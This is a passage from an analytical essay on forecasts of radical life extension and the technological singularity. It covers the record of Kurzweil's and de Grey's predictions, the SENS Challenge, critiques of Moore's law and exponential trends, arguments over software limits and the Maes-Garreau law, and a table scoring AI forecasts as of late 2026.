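| 2004, with Grossman | The means to stop and even reverse ageing | 2024 |
| 2006 | More than a year added to remaining life expectancy every year | 2021 |
| 2006 | Radical life extension, "only a couple of decades away" | About 2026 |
| 2024 | Escape velocity for "the most diligent and informed people" | Around 2030 |
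| 2024 | Disease and ageing largely overcome | End of the 2030s |

The dates of 2014, 2021 and 2024 have passed, and the forecast of a couple of decades is due about now. None of the four has come true. Even Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, still placed escape velocity several years in the future. He is less responsible for the 2014 date than for the others, because the book credits it to "many experts". The book says its authors shared the expectation for 2024.

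Between 2006 and 2024, he moved his date for escape velocity from 2021 to 2030. The forecast also narrowed. In 2004 it covered human life expectancy in general, which governments measure, but by 2024 it covered only the people who take the best care of themselves.

His reasons had also changed. In 2006 he relied mainly on faster sequencing and new ways to control genes. In 2024 he expected artificial intelligence to discover treatments, and computer simulations to produce some safety and efficacy data in hours instead of the years a clinical trial takes. He also added a fourth bridge, a backup copy of the mind, which he thought would become realistic near the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

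Simulations would have to save a lot of time for the 2030 forecast to come true. Bostrom's 2005 review reported the gerontologist Richard Miller's estimate that ageing experiments in mammals usually take more than four years. Researchers also lacked a good way to measure ageing without waiting for animals to die. A reliable simulation could remove this delay, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against results in real patients.

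### The gerontologists' objection

In *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress* (EMBO Reports, July 2005), de Grey argued that open discussion of postponing ageing would attract public interest and influence funding. Warner, Anderson and colleagues replied in the same journal that November with *Science fact and the SENS agenda*. Huber Warner had headed the programme on the biology of ageing at the US National Institute on Aging, and his 27 co-signatories included many of the field's leading researchers.

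Critics dismissed de Grey's SENS proposals as scientifically unrealistic. They accused him of presenting unsupported proposals as scientific ideas, and stressed that none of his treatments, used alone, had ever extended the life of any organism. They also warned about the side effects of removing the cell's telomere-lengthening machinery, and urged him to apply for public research money as other scientists did.

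The signatories objected to the claim that a complete programme of repair was already in sight, not to the goal of slowing ageing. Two of them, Jay Olshansky and Bruce Carnes, had predicted in an earlier position paper that scientists might eventually find ways to slow it. Miller, another signatory, had complained that basic research on ageing received too little money.

De Grey replied in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005), comparing his critics to Lord Kelvin, who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible in 1895. He argued that medicine is a kind of engineering, and engineers do not expect each part to do the work of the whole. His example was Henry Ford, who did not warn customers that a car's components stay still when someone pours burning petrol on them. De Grey also pointed out that none of the signatories had attended his recent conference,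 while many people who had declined to sign had.

De Grey's point about the parts is fair, because if seven kinds of damage can each kill, repairing only one may barely extend life. But each repair should still do its own job. A drug meant to break the links in stiff arteries should make the arteries less stiff, and de Grey could cite a clinical trial in which one such drug had done so. The other repairs needed similar tests, and the cancer plan had to be safe as well as effective.

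He also argued that people who don't know the earlier work are too pessimistic about how long a technology will take. That may have been true of some signatories, but it does not support any particular date, because someone could read every paper on SENS and still not know how long the remaining work would take.

### The SENS Challenge

MIT's magazine Technology Review published a long profile of de Grey in February 2005. MIT Technology Review's *Be Sane about Antiaging Science* (2005), an editorial published with the profile, called his forecast absurd. Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* quotes the magazine as later calling the profile its most widely read story of the year. The editor, Jason Pontin, could not persuade leading biologists to publish a detailed criticism, so the magazine offered a prize for one.

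Technology Review and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to found, each put up half of the $20,000 prize. According to Live Science, the contest was open to any molecular biologist with a doctorate from a recognised institution. To win, an entrant had to show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate".

The five judges were Craig Venter, who had led the private effort to sequence the human genome, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the former Microsoft technology chief Nathan Myhrvold, and two company founders, Anita Goel and Vikram Kumar. The blog post *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (crabsallover, 2010) reproduces the magazine's report of the result. Five teams entered, but only three met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each of the three, and the entrants answered him.

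In July 2006 the judges decided that nobody had won. Myhrvold, writing for all of them, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" that some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt. He added that he would be surprised if de Grey was right in most of his claims. The judges thought the best entry was by the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues, who received $10,000 for careful scholarship and gave the money to the American Federation for Aging Research.

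Estep's team rejected the verdict in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (Estep 2006), objecting that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise and that the judges had ignored evidence of false statements in de Grey's reply. For example, de Grey had cited a mouse study as evidence that epimutations, changes in how cells switch genes on and off, increase more slowly with age. Estep replied that they kept increasing at every age measured in the study's normal mice and levelled off only in a mutant group.

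This example matters to the forecast because de Grey had left most mutations and epimutations off his list. He included those that cause cancer, but believed the rest accumulate too slowly to do harm until people live several times longer than anyone does now. If he was wrong, researchers would need at least one more repair.

Both sides could claim some support from the result. The contest was very hard for critics to win because they had to show that SENS did not deserve debate, and a plan can deserve debate even if it will probably fail. The judges' decision gave no indication of whether SENS would work in mice within ten years or in people within 25.

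### How the forecasts have fared

The 2005 editorial gives a life expectancy of 77 years and a few months for an American born in 2002. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* (2022) gives just over 77. The COVID-19 pandemic had raised death rates by then, so the comparison understates the underlying progress. But the same paper also describes a longer slowdown, with annual growth in life expectancy falling from about 0.3 per cent half a century earlier to about 0.05 per cent, which adds about two weeks a year to a life expectancy of 77.

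For Kurzweil and Grossman's 2004 statement to come true on time, life expectancy would have had to rise by more than a year every year, or more than twelve years between 2014 and 2026. No country has come close to that. Even if the longest-lived countries had kept up their historical gain of three months a year, they would have gained only three years in that time.

Scientists can now sequence DNA far more cheaply than in 1990, but American life expectancy has not started rising faster. Kurzweil cannot predict when a treatment will arrive from how fast data is growing, and his forecast of brain science has the same problem.

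De Grey's mouse milestone has not been reached either. He predicted that the announcement of such mice would cause "pandemonium", with people abandoning dangerous jobs and spending much more on health care in the hope of living long enough for the human version. None of this has happened. In *Eric Topol, MD, Discusses Longevity, AI, and Evidence-Based Medicine*, an interview from April 2026, the cardiologist said that biotechnology companies had reversed or markedly slowed ageing in mice and rats, but not in humans. These advances fall short of the trebling of remaining lifespan that de Grey had specified.

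De Grey's list includes one of the methods Topol mentioned, drugs that destroy harmful old cells, but not another, which reprogrammes adult cells to a younger state. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats SENS as one of two prominent frameworks for understanding ageing as several connected processes. Researchers evidently still consider SENS worth debating, as the judges did in 2006.

Unlike Kurzweil's dates, de Grey's mouse forecast depended on funding, so de Grey can say it never fell due. Large sums arrived later. MIT Technology Review (2022) lists $3 billion for the company Altos Labs, more than $100 million for the company NewLimit, and plans by the Saudi-backed Hevolution Foundation to spend $1 billion a year. If the ten years began in 2022, the mice would be due by 2032. But these organisations chose their own approaches, so de Grey could still argue that nobody has paid for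 the programme he described. A condition this specific is reasonable in a research plan, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute.

The dispute over mutations has also continued. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) models how long people would live if medicine eliminated every major process of ageing except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. The median lifespan in the model is 146 to 194 years, about twice the present 79. This conflicts with de Grey's belief that such mutations would do no harm until people were several times older than anyone today. The model does not rule out escape velocity, because it assumes no transplants and no treatments that reduce mutations. People who lived to 150 would give researchers many decades to work on the remaining problem.

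Slow past gains in life expectancy do not by themselves refute a forecast of new treatments for ageing. Life expectancy rose in the twentieth century mainly because medicine and sanitation prevented early deaths, especially from infections. Those methods have less left to achieve in rich countries, so their gains should shrink whether or not a way to repair ageing is close. A treatment still in the laboratory has no effect on national death rates, so those rates cannot show when it will arrive.

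Life expectancy statistics count against forecasts of gains that should have appeared by now, including Kurzweil's for 2014 and 2021. For later dates, human trials of new treatments are better evidence than the past trend in life expectancy. A treatment that restored the health of older patients in a large trial would make the dates around 2030 much more plausible, even if national life expectancy had not yet risen.

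Kurzweil's 2030 forecast will be difficult to judge even then, because nobody can observe one person's remaining life expectancy, and whether someone has reached escape velocity depends on treatments that do not yet exist. Statisticians could check whether death rates at each age fell by about 10 per cent a year among especially health-conscious people. They would need several years of data, and would have to separate the effect of new treatments from that of the group's better health at the start.

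## The case that the dates were wrong

Some critics of the machine-intelligence dates doubted that the growth curves were as regular or as durable as Kurzweil claimed. Others accepted the hardware trend but doubted that software would keep up. A third group suspected the forecasters of making predictions that could not be proved wrong, or of choosing dates they hoped to live to see.

### How regular was Moore's law?

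Ilkka Tuomi, a former Nokia researcher, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law had never held in any of the forms people quoted. In 1965 Moore wrote about chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. When he revised the law in 1975, he counted components on the most complex chips. In the 1980s people began to give the doubling time as eighteen months, and in the 1990s they applied that figure to the power of processors and then to computing power at a fixed price. Mollick (2006) likewise found it hard to treat such different statements as one prediction.

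Moore's law was about right over three decades but unreliable within any one of them. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every two years, as Moore said in 1975. Tuomi checked the law against Intel's own list of processors. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months in the early Pentium families. Growth then sped up, partly because Intel moved memory, which packs transistors more densely, onto the processor chip.

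Prices matter more to Kurzweil's argument, because he calculated 2045 from computing per dollar. Tuomi collected economists' estimates of how fast personal computer prices fell, adjusted for quality. He concluded that prices had never halved every eighteen months, but he seems to have made an arithmetic mistake. His halving times are the doubling times of a quantity that rises by the same percentage each year. A price that falls by 41 per cent a year halves in 16 months, not 24.

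| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Halving time Tuomi gives | Halving time the fall implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, early 1990s | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, late 1990s | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

With the correction, the estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and his colleagues support Kurzweil, since they show prices falling faster and faster. Ariel Pakes's estimate does not, although it covers almost the same years as Berndt's last one. The two economists disagree about how much a better computer is worth to its buyer. The mistake does not undermine Tuomi's more cautious conclusion that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted prices. Kurzweil could answer that he was counting calculations per second. That measure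 avoids the problem but leaves out the memory, disks and connections that often limit what a computer can do.

The economist Arnold Kling, summarising Tuomi in *The Pessimist*, thought the true doubling time might be closer to three years and noted that this would greatly affect Kurzweil's long-range forecasts. The last stage of the 2045 calculation needs about thirty doublings after 2031, which would take until about 2121 at three years each.

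Tuomi also attributed the chip industry's rapid growth to demand from outside it. Something that grows at a fixed percentage rate, like money in a savings account, depends on nothing outside itself, but chip makers depended on customers. Whenever demand threatened to run out, somebody outside the industry invented a new use for chips, first digital clocks and calculators, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the personal computer, then the Web. The industry struggled when customers were slow to appear. Intel's processors stopped getting faster for about three and a half years after 1982, and in the mid-1980s slump demand was about a third of what customers had forecast.

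With the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil explains why better computers make it easier to build better computers, but not why customers would keep wanting them. In 2007 Vinge imagined what would happen if they stopped. Kurzweil could reply that the slump of the 1980s barely shows on a chart covering a century, and that people had always found uses for cheaper computing. That is a good reason to expect them to keep finding uses, but it is based on the history of demand rather than on any property of the technology.

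### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, collected much of the historical data in Kurzweil's book and then became his most persistent critic. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their rivalry is almost entirely about whether human progress is following an exponential curve or is halfway up an S-curve.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argued that all natural growth eventually levels off. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. If *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the time of the midpoint and *a* the steepness, then the size at time *t* is

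*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. Without the 1, the formula becomes

*X* ≈ *M* e^(*a*(*t* − *t*₀))

which is an ordinary exponential. The table compares an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100 with the exponential that matches its early growth.

| S-curve | Exponential | Excess of the exponential |
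|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 13 | 14.9 | 15% |
| 25 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 90 | 900 | 900% |

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) took a gap of 15 per cent as the point where nobody could confuse an exponential curve with an S-curve. Before that point, either curve could fit imperfect data. A trend may therefore look exponential whether its ceiling is eight times the present level or a million times, so we cannot tell from the early data which forecast to believe.

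Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee" of the curve, Kurzweil's term for the stage where growth starts to look explosive. In three cases (world population, American oil production and transistors on a chip), he judged that the knee came at 3 to 28 per cent of the final level. On that basis, computers could improve by a factor of less than 100 after 2045. Their speed would level off at around 10²⁵ operations a second, whereas Kurzweil expected it to reach 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

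Modis had already undermined this argument earlier in the same article, where he plotted one exponential at four vertical scales and the knee moved from time 70 to time 7. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no knee, and the ceiling he calculated depends on when an observer finds the growth impressive.

Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's statistics was stronger. Kurzweil put a correlation coefficient on his charts to show how well an exponential fitted, but two straight lines can be perfectly correlated even if one is steep and the other nearly flat. Using a better measure, Modis found that an S-curve fitted the history of American economic output about three times as well as an exponential. An S-curve can always fit at least as well, because one with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, but a threefold improvement is still large. He also objected that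 Kurzweil found double-exponential growth only after dividing performance by price, and that this growth might just reflect a rising S-curve for performance and a falling one for price.

Double-exponential growth is at least mathematically coherent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives it from a feedback in which a technology at level *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*. This rate lies between *A*, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and *A*², which Kurzweil rejected, so he needs a feedback that strengthens only slightly as technology improves.

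Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but his forecast assumed that a new technology would take over from the old one. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replied that growth slows between one S-curve and the next while things reorganise. The 2012 chapter adds that a whole series of S-curves sits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil's chart of computing shows no long pause at any of its four changes of technology, which counts against the claim that growth slows between curves. The chart can't settle whether there is a larger curve that levels off, because the early part of that curve would look exponential too.

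Tyler Emerson, who then ran the Singularity Institute, defended Kurzweil by pointing to the limits of physics. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. Emerson thought a critic would need extraordinary evidence to show that a century-old trend would slow down so far below that limit. Lloyd's figure does refute the argument that computing must soon stop improving because all growth eventually ends. But a technology can stop improving well before it reaches its physical limits. Airlines, for example, do not fly aircraft much faster than Concorde, although such aircraft are physically possible.

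Another reason to be wary of S-curves is that forecasters can set the ceiling too low, as Modis himself did. In 2012 he wrote that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside America and Europe it would level off at 33 per cent within about ten years, though he expected it to rise again eventually. More than 90 per cent of Americans and over two-thirds of the world's people now use the Internet. He also predicted that the number of transistors on a processor would grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. He cited an Intel chip of 2012 that had about 3 billion, and ten years later Apple was selling a processor, made of two joined chips, with 114 billion.

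### Counting milestones

Kurzweil opened his case with charts of milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that come closer and closer together. Modis, who had assembled the data, explained that the fifteen lists Kurzweil presented as independent were not. One was an average Modis had made of thirteen of the others. He had guessed a second list himself and supplied the dates for a third, and both relied heavily on the remaining twelve. Another list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period and came with dates.

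People know more about recent events and divide them more finely. This is the main difficulty, and better sources would not remove it. A historian might list the telephone, radio, television and Internet separately but treat the development of language as one event. Milestones would then cluster near the present even if the pace of change had been constant.

Modis relied heavily on the same kind of list in his own work. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the method, in which the importance of a milestone equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, fitted an S-curve to 28 such milestones and found that the world was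 50.1 per cent of the way up it in 1990. If that is right, change has been slowing since then.

The two curves lead to different predictions. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update to his original article twenty years later, Modis noted that the exponential required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. This would be a good test if people could agree on what counts as a milestone. Someone could nominate the smartphone or deep learning, the technique behind most recent artificial intelligence, and Modis has no rule for rejecting them. He also suggested that the 2033 milestone, which falls between Kurzweil's two dates, might be a cluster of achievements in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

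Kurzweil calculated the 2045 date without the milestone charts. He used them to argue that computing is one case of a universal law, which would be a reason to expect a successor to the silicon chip to arrive on time. Without the charts, he has only the record of computing to support that expectation.

### Slow progress elsewhere

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, claimed that innovation had been declining for more than a century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took a published list of important events in science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. He found a similar decline, starting later, in American patents per person.

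Much of this result comes from dividing by population. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so if people had made the same number of important innovations in both years, Huebner's rate would still have fallen by more than three-quarters. A singularity depends on the total, which can rise while the rate per head falls. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) does not make this distinction and reports that the *number* of patents has been declining since the nineteenth century.

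Huebner's list also counts every event equally, and historians have had much longer to recognise the important inventions of the 1870s than those of the 1990s. This bias works in the opposite direction to the one in Kurzweil's milestones, and nobody knows the size of either. Still, the fall in advances per person may mean that advances are getting harder to find. To show that, Huebner should have divided the number of advances by the number of researchers rather than by world population, since most people don't try to invent anything.

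The Australian economist John Quiggin used examples rather than an index to argue that progress was slow. In *Singularity draft review*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber in October 2005, he wrote that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited. He added that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. In his view, technological progress had become very slow outside computing, though people who worked with computers felt it was rapid.

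A commenter objected that the book was late because of publishing contracts, since a publisher could have sent it over the Internet in minutes. That is true, and it suggests that institutions can delay a technology long after engineers have finished developing it. Believers in the Singularity made the more ambitious argument that nobody would care about slow ships once machines could assemble goods on the spot from raw atoms. Quiggin was unconvinced. The argument dismisses the problem of slow ships by assuming that one of the most doubtful parts of the forecast will come true.

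He did take Moore's law seriously. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post from the previous month, he asked whether cheap computing would speed up the whole economy, and thought the answer depended on how much more computing people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more on computing, and its share of the economy rises. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend a quarter less and the share falls.

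In the first case, a growing part of the economy speeds up to the pace of Moore's law, as communications did around 1990, when its technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent. In the second, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Kling's note on Tuomi shows how computing's share of the economy affects growth. If productivity in computers grows by 20 per cent a year, they add 1.2 percentage points to growth when they make up 6 per cent of the economy, and 6 points when they make up 30 per cent.

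Quiggin judged that people responded to lower prices slightly more strongly than was needed for the share to start rising. He remained unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but thought even a small chance of very rapid growth was worth planning for. His criticism is more useful than Huebner's because it identifies something measurable. Neither author shows that computers themselves would improve more slowly than Kurzweil expected, so their evidence counts mainly against a general acceleration of technology and against a quick transformation of society once intelligent machines exist.

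### Software and the limits of understanding

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, thought the forecasts went wrong on software. In his essay *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000), he argued that programmers had not learned to write very large programs that work reliably, and that they used up each gain in hardware on bloated code. Engineers already had a saying, which Tuomi quotes as Wirth's law, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Moore agreed. He had noticed that many things took longer on his new 196-megahertz machine than on his old 60-megahertz one.

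Kurzweil answered Lanier with the history of speech recognition. A program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized a thousand words and required the user to pause between them. By 2000 a $50 program recognized a hundred thousand and could handle continuous speech. This is a fair reply to the claim that software never improves. It is less convincing about minds, because speech recognition has a clear goal, printing the words somebody said, which programmers understood years before they achieved it.

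Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that people in his field can often state a problem clearly, know exactly what would count as a solution and still have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody has to answer first, and to avoid estimating how long the original will take. He thought building a human-level mind depended on many such questions, most of them unsolved. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.

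His experience of artificial intelligence research had given him the impression that the field was exciting but still had very far to go. If he had to guess, he would have said that human-level machines were "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises. He also doubted that such machines would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. In the theory of computation, any machine above a fairly low threshold can simulate any other, only more slowly. If minds are like that, people could understand a superhuman intelligence by following its reasoning in extreme slow motion. This is somewhat reassuring in principle, but a person who needed a thousand years to follow one day's events would still have lost control of them.

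Yudkowsky replied in the comments and agreed with more of this than Kurzweil would have, since he also thought nobody can schedule a fundamental discovery. But he accused Aaronson of treating ignorance of how to build a mind as knowledge that it would take a long time. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century before it was achieved and five years before. Michael Vassar, another commenter, added that very few human goals had taken centuries of steady work and essentially none had taken millennia.

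Yudkowsky's point is the strongest reply to the whole argument from software. If we do not know what is missing, we have no more basis for saying 2200 than for saying 2029. But this doesn't support Kurzweil's narrow forecast, because it makes the range of possible dates very wide. Aaronson's reasons for not giving a date still hold, even if his guess of centuries doesn't.

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the case more systematically in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article in *Technology Review*. Their argument was roughly as follows.

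1. The law of accelerating returns describes past progress. It is not a law of physics, and it can stop holding.
2. Faster hardware will not produce a human-level mind without the right software.
3. To write that software, people first need a scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought.
4. Understanding a complicated natural system gets harder as it advances, because each discovery reveals more detail that needs its own explanation. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
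5. The Singularity will therefore not arrive by 2045 unless somebody makes breakthroughs that no trend can predict.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week or so later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He made four main points.

1. Individual inventions are unpredictable, but together they follow a regular trend, just as a gas has a predictable pressure although each molecule moves at random.
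2. Software improves quickly too. On one standard planning problem, computers became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better methods for the other 43,000.
3. The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be.
4. Machines can acquire knowledge without people having to program it. IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, got much of its knowledge by reading.

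The gas comparison is circular. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because it contains so many molecules that no single one matters much. Computing had only a handful of major technologies, and progress in artificial intelligence might depend on one or two missing ideas. The planning problem is much better evidence that software can improve faster than hardware, but it is again a task with a known goal. The genome argument is no stronger here than it was in support of 2029.

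Neither side measured the complexity brake. Whether it slows progress depends on how fast the difficulty of each advance grows compared with the amount of work people can do. If each advance takes 10 per cent more work than the last, and better tools and more researchers let people do 10 per cent more work each year, they will keep making advances at a constant rate. If the work they can do grows by 20 per cent a year, progress will at first speed up, and if it grows by 5 per cent, progress will slow down. Allen and Greaves gave reasons to think that brain science was getting harder, Kurzweil gave reasons to think that its tools were getting better, and both could be right.

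The third premise of Allen and Greaves's argument is the most vulnerable. Engineers sometimes build things that work before anybody can explain why, and people bred animals for thousands of years without a theory of genetics. Kurzweil disputes this premise in his fourth point, but his own main argument for 2029 also relied on understanding the brain. Programmers have since trained language models on huge quantities of text without that understanding, so if human-level machines come from this work, Allen and Greaves will have been wrong for a reason that Kurzweil treated as secondary.

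### Predictions that are hard to lose

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained that Kurzweil's clearest predictions were often unoriginal and that most of the others had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail. His main example was a statement from a February 2005 talk: "By 2010 computers will disappear."

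Taken literally, the statement was false. Kurzweil meant that computers would become so small that people would carry and wear them without noticing. Smartphones and tablets were everywhere by 2010, which fits this looser reading. But the BlackBerry and the Treo, two early smartphones, had been on sale since 2002, and Rennie suggested that some of Kurzweil's audience probably had one in their pockets. On the looser reading, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it, except for the claim that such devices would become smaller, cleverer and more popular.

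This suggests testing whether a forecast was still false when it was made, under the reading that later makes it true. The disappearing computer fails this test, as does part of Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and information services over networks. The French were already doing much the same thing at home through Minitel, a telephone-based service with nearly three million terminals by 1987. Kurzweil deserves credit for expecting the computers to be portable and wireless.

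Rennie was too generous in one respect. In the same talk, just after a vaguer prediction, Kurzweil said that by 2010 devices would write images directly onto the retina and give people full-immersion virtual reality. This prediction was specific enough to check, and it did not come true.

Kurzweil's defences made the problem worse, because he read one prediction narrowly and another loosely. He had predicted eyeglasses that projected images into the wearer's eyes, and counted this as correct because a few such systems existed and he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and insisted that they were. A 2008 market survey forecast that such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6 per cent of the rest of the chip market, even by 2015.

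Kurzweil protested that his critics picked out a few failures from more than a hundred predictions. He had a point, since a fair assessment has to cover all of them, and someone other than the forecaster should score them. He could also point to his bet with Kapor, because someone who wanted only safe predictions would not have agreed to 24 hours of interviews, a committee and a deadline. Rennie's charge is much weaker against the 2029 date than against the 2045 date, which Kurzweil defined partly by a quantity of computing and partly by a transformation that no committee could certify.

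### Did they choose dates they would live to see?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked up colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. She plotted the date each one gave against the year that person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case, and each researcher seemed to expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them.

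The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes-Garreau law, which he named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall just within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's evidence was anecdotal, and the best-known forecasters of machine intelligence fit the law badly. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and would be 97 in 2045. Vinge, who was born in 1944 and died in 2024, would have been in his mid-eighties at the end of his range. De Grey fits much better. He was born in 1963 and gave even odds of human anti-ageing treatments by about 2030, when he will be in his late sixties.

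Even if forecasters had a motive, that would not show their dates were wrong. People who want to live longer have a good reason to study how soon they might be able to, and some of them could be right. The law would matter if it held widely, because we could then learn very little about the technology from the dates, which would mostly reflect the forecasters' ages.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions about artificial intelligence they started with, 95 gave a date for human-level machines, and they reduced each of these to a single year. Where they could find the forecaster's age, they estimated when that person would likely die and compared that year with the predicted date. If the law held in its strict form, the differences would cluster around zero, but many people gave dates well before their own likely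 deaths, and many well after.

The test is less decisive against a looser version of the law, in which people prefer a date before they die. But that version is hard to tell apart from ordinary optimism, because a forty-year-old who expects a machine in twenty years will probably live to see it, whether or not the thought of dying influenced the forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they examined put human-level machines 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. A date about twenty years away suits the forecaster because it is close enough to interest an audience or a funder, but far enough away that the forecaster will seldom have to answer for it.

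Kurzweil only partly fits the pattern of always promising a breakthrough in twenty years. When he published the 2029 date in 1999, it was thirty years away, and he kept to it, so by 2005 it was 24 years away. Moravec fits the pattern better, because his successive estimates pushed his date back by more than forty years.

AI Impacts later reexamined the same collection and also concluded that the Maes-Garreau law probably does not hold for human-level machines. It found that public statements from before and after 2000 had similar horizons, though those from before 1980 were more optimistic. It also found that surveys gave dates about ten years later than public statements did. The most likely reason is that people who expect a breakthrough soon are more inclined to write about it, while those who expect nothing for a century mostly say nothing until asked. The AGI-09 survey had a milder form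 of this selection bias.

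## How the machine-intelligence forecasts have fared

By late 2026, several of the forecast dates had passed, and the best-known ones, 2029 and 2030, were three or four years away. The table lists the main forecasts roughly by predicted date.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More probable than not that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
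| Kurzweil, 2001 | A supercomputer matches the capacity of one brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | 2010 | Missed by three years |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Researchers know enough about how the cortex learns to write the software ("a wild guess") | 2012 | Too vague to judge |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A personal computer costing a few thousand dollars matches one brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Missed |
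| Bostrom, 1998 | A supercomputer performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, his upper estimate for a brain | 2015 to 2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer performs 10¹⁴ instructions a second, his estimate for a brain | 2020s | Met or nearly met, depending on which operations count |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Surprised if greater-than-human intelligence comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open, though the lower limit held |
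| AGI-09 respondents, 2009 | An even chance that a machine has passed the Turing test | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity, a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Open, and hard to judge even then |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines equal people at moving about, handling objects and dealing with others | About 2048 | Open |

Forecasts of the speed of the largest computers were fairly accurate. China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2013, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Neither was intelligent, which fits Vinge and Kurzweil's view that the software would take longer than the hardware. Bostrom's guess about the cortex is harder to judge. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of research, but its designers had not worked out how the cortex learns.

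Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* notes.

### Scoring Kurzweil's 1999 predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book also included many smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019, which people have since checked. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86 per cent in total. He rated another 17 partly correct and three wrong.

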